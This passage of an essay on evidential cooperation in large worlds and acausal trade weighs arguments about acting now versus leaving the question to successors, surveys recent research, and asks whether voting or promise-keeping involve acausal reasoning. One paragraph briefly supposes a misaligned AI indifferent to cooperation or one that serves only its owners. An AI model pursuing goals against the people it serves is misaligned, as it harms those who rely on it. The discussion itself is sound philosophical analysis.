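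He also thinks such people should worry slightly less about human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might settle the space humans left empty. But he doubts this would even halve the value of preventing extinction. Finnveden also accepts the argument against promoting one's own values at the expense of other cooperators' values. But he says it doesn't currently seem very relevant to decisions, because the contests he thinks important, such as those between AI companies, aren't mainly about values.

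ECL could make a larger difference to how much we prioritize preventing suffering. Our picture of a good future could depend on accidents of human history, so many more agents may share our dislike of suffering than share that picture. If ten times as many agents share the dislike, but their correlation with us is half as strong, ECL makes preventing suffering five times as valuable relative to creating that future. Finnveden says he has thought about this item less than any other on his list.

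### Acting now or leaving it to successors

The best argument for waiting is that later decision makers will probably know much more about which values exist elsewhere. They may also have to decide directly what to do with distant regions of space. Finnveden is therefore inclined to leave most questions about ECL to them and consider now only what is urgent. We would get the compromise wrong, but they can work it out if they are wise and well informed.

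But they may never consider the question. People might build a misaligned AI that has no interest in ECL, or one that does what its owners want, and the owners might not want it to think about ECL. An AI could also have good values but reason badly about such an unfamiliar subject. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives these as reasons to influence AI systems early. It acknowledges that they matter most if different thinkers won't eventually reach the same conclusions about decision theory. If everyone who thinks long enough will accept ECL anyway, influencing AI systems early adds little.

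Even a small effect on what successors do could be valuable if Oesterheld's guess is right. His range implies that universal cooperation is worth an extra 50% to 400% of one's resources. Suppose Ada's civilisation can raise the chance that its successors cooperate by one percentage point, and similar civilisations do the same. If the gains rise in proportion, this is worth 0.5% to 4% of its resources. Many civilisations, whatever their values, could also prepare their successors to cooperate. Some would fail, but all would benefit from those that succeeded. The effort has to be sincere, because a token effort is evidence that others make token efforts too.

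Leaving the question to successors who learn quickly is also risky. Knowledge can destroy correlation, so a civilisation that first learns everything about its partners may lose the correlation it needs to trade with them. This seems to favour committing early, but a badly chosen commitment can't be taken back, and haste is what makes commitment races dangerous. Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

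Work on ECL could also take effort away from alignment. Buhler would add that the successors may be no better placed than we are, because he doubts that anyone will ever find the evidence needed to meet his second condition. That seems too confident, since he can't know what a much more advanced civilisation could find out. On balance, the argument for waiting is stronger for anything that requires a view about what particular aliens want than for keeping the question open, which requires no such view.

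### The state of research

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper and much of the later work, says that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities". Its *2025 Plans* allocated most of its research effort to experiments with language models, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research aimed mainly at reducing conflict and promoting cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI. It still did some conceptual work on acausal questions in 2025. The change in priorities does not show that the Center thinks ECL is wrong, but it knows the arguments for ECL well and has chosen to put most of its effort elsewhere.

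Individuals still write about the subject. LessWrong's index page for *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists three posts from 2025, including Buhler's from October. DiGiovanni's sceptical post followed in December. The index lists three more from March and April 2026. In one of them, *Universes can specialize*, Zach Stein-Perlman proposes that each universe produce the goods in which it has the greatest comparative advantage.

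The most detailed recent argument for acting on ECL is Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which concerns things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of a good that everyone values a little, so she fills hers with simulations. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million galaxies of it in place of her one galaxy of simulations. She values each of those galaxies a thousandth as much, so she would be a thousand times better off.

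Normally, each would prefer to keep her own simulations while the others switched. ECL removes this temptation to the extent that her keeping them is evidence that the others keep theirs. She also doesn't have to learn any values she doesn't share, because she is making something she wants herself. She only has to know which of her own wants are common, which is easier than meeting Buhler's second condition.

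This argument also avoids part of the problem of value-sharers. Suppose Ada has a 1% correlation with each of a thousand agents, and would otherwise spend a unit of resources on her own comfort. If she spends it on the shared good instead, she can expect the others to add ten units, making eleven in total. She doesn't care about the others' comfort, so she loses nothing when they give it up, even if they are very like her. She should therefore switch if a unit of the shared good is worth more than one eleventh as much to her as a unit spent on her own comfort. But if she would otherwise have spent the unit on something her value-sharers also produce for her, she loses a little each time one of them switches. Writers at Forethought disagree about how closely agents' private values correlate with how they make decisions, and so about how large the gains would be.

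They also note that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good it does. If preferences work this way, people wouldn't spend more on the shared good if it became cheaper. Finnveden similarly says that learning how large the future might be has probably already made him as unselfish as an abstract argument about high stakes can.

A critic of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a LessWrong post by a user called Tom, raised a more basic doubt, arguing that nobody can be very sure acausal trade happens at all as long as every formal decision theory has serious flaws. Tom answered that he wasn't very sure either, but that people don't have to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. The comparison is weak because nearly everyone agreed about murder before there were any ethical theories, and there is no such agreement about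 acausal trade. The critic added that nobody thought updatelessness worth investigating for the first half century of decision theory. Researchers may well have missed other possibilities too.

### Whether people already do it

Some defenders instead claim that people engage in something like acausal trade all the time. One LessWrong contributor describes trade between isolated civilisations as an extreme case, and argues that ordinary commerce and cooperation between ancestors and descendants fit the same model. On this view, people need only a rough idea of how others behave, not proofs or simulations. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, gave voting as an example, since citizens often vote in the hope that others will too, so that they benefit as a group.

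A decision can rely on predictions about other people without being acausal. A shopkeeper can expect customers to pay and still follow CDT, for example. She would be reasoning acausally only if she treated her own honesty as a reason to expect theirs, apart from any influence she has on them. She rarely needs to do this in ordinary commerce, because courts and reputation already give both sides a reason to be honest.

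Voting looks more promising, since one vote seldom decides anything. But another reader thought that hardly anyone votes because of formal reasoning. Some people vote because they are voters, some think it is pointless, and some don't notice the election. He compared the first two groups to rocks with "Vote" and "Don't vote" painted on them, and wondered whether the rocks could count as coordinating. The person he was talking to said they couldn't. Two ants in an anthill act alike because they are similar physical systems, but they coordinate acausally only if their choices are affected by a model of what would follow from choosing differently. This seems a better definition than one based on similarity alone, which would count any two similar objects as coordinating.

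Suppose a woman lives on an island where the polls close last, and she wants turnout elsewhere to have been high. If she votes out of habit or duty, she will vote whether or not she has heard the turnout figures. If she votes only because her vote is evidence about other people's votes, she should lose interest in voting once she hears the figures, unless she follows a policy in the way UDT recommends. Many voters are probably moved more by habit or duty than by this evidence. Some also vote because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't, or because their country fines people who don't vote.

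Honouring the wishes of the dead is the hardest case to explain in ordinary terms. Sometimes there are ordinary reasons to do it. Courts enforce wills, and a woman who does what her dead parents wanted sets an example to her children. But suppose a dying friend gives her money in return for a promise to tend his garden, and nobody else knows about it. After his death, tending the garden can't benefit him or improve her reputation. He made the bargain because he predicted that she would keep it, so it resembles reciprocity between Ada and Ben. But affection and conscience could explain why she keeps her word without any acausal reasoning. And her friend could predict what she would do because he had known her for years, whereas Ben can't get to know Ada that way.

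Evidential reasoning might still justify voting and keeping promises, even if it doesn't explain why people do so. But it would only give people who already do these things another reason to do them. The argument could change what someone does only if she would otherwise have stayed at home on election day. If she votes because of it, her decision is evidence mainly about other people whom the same argument might persuade, and there are probably very few of them.
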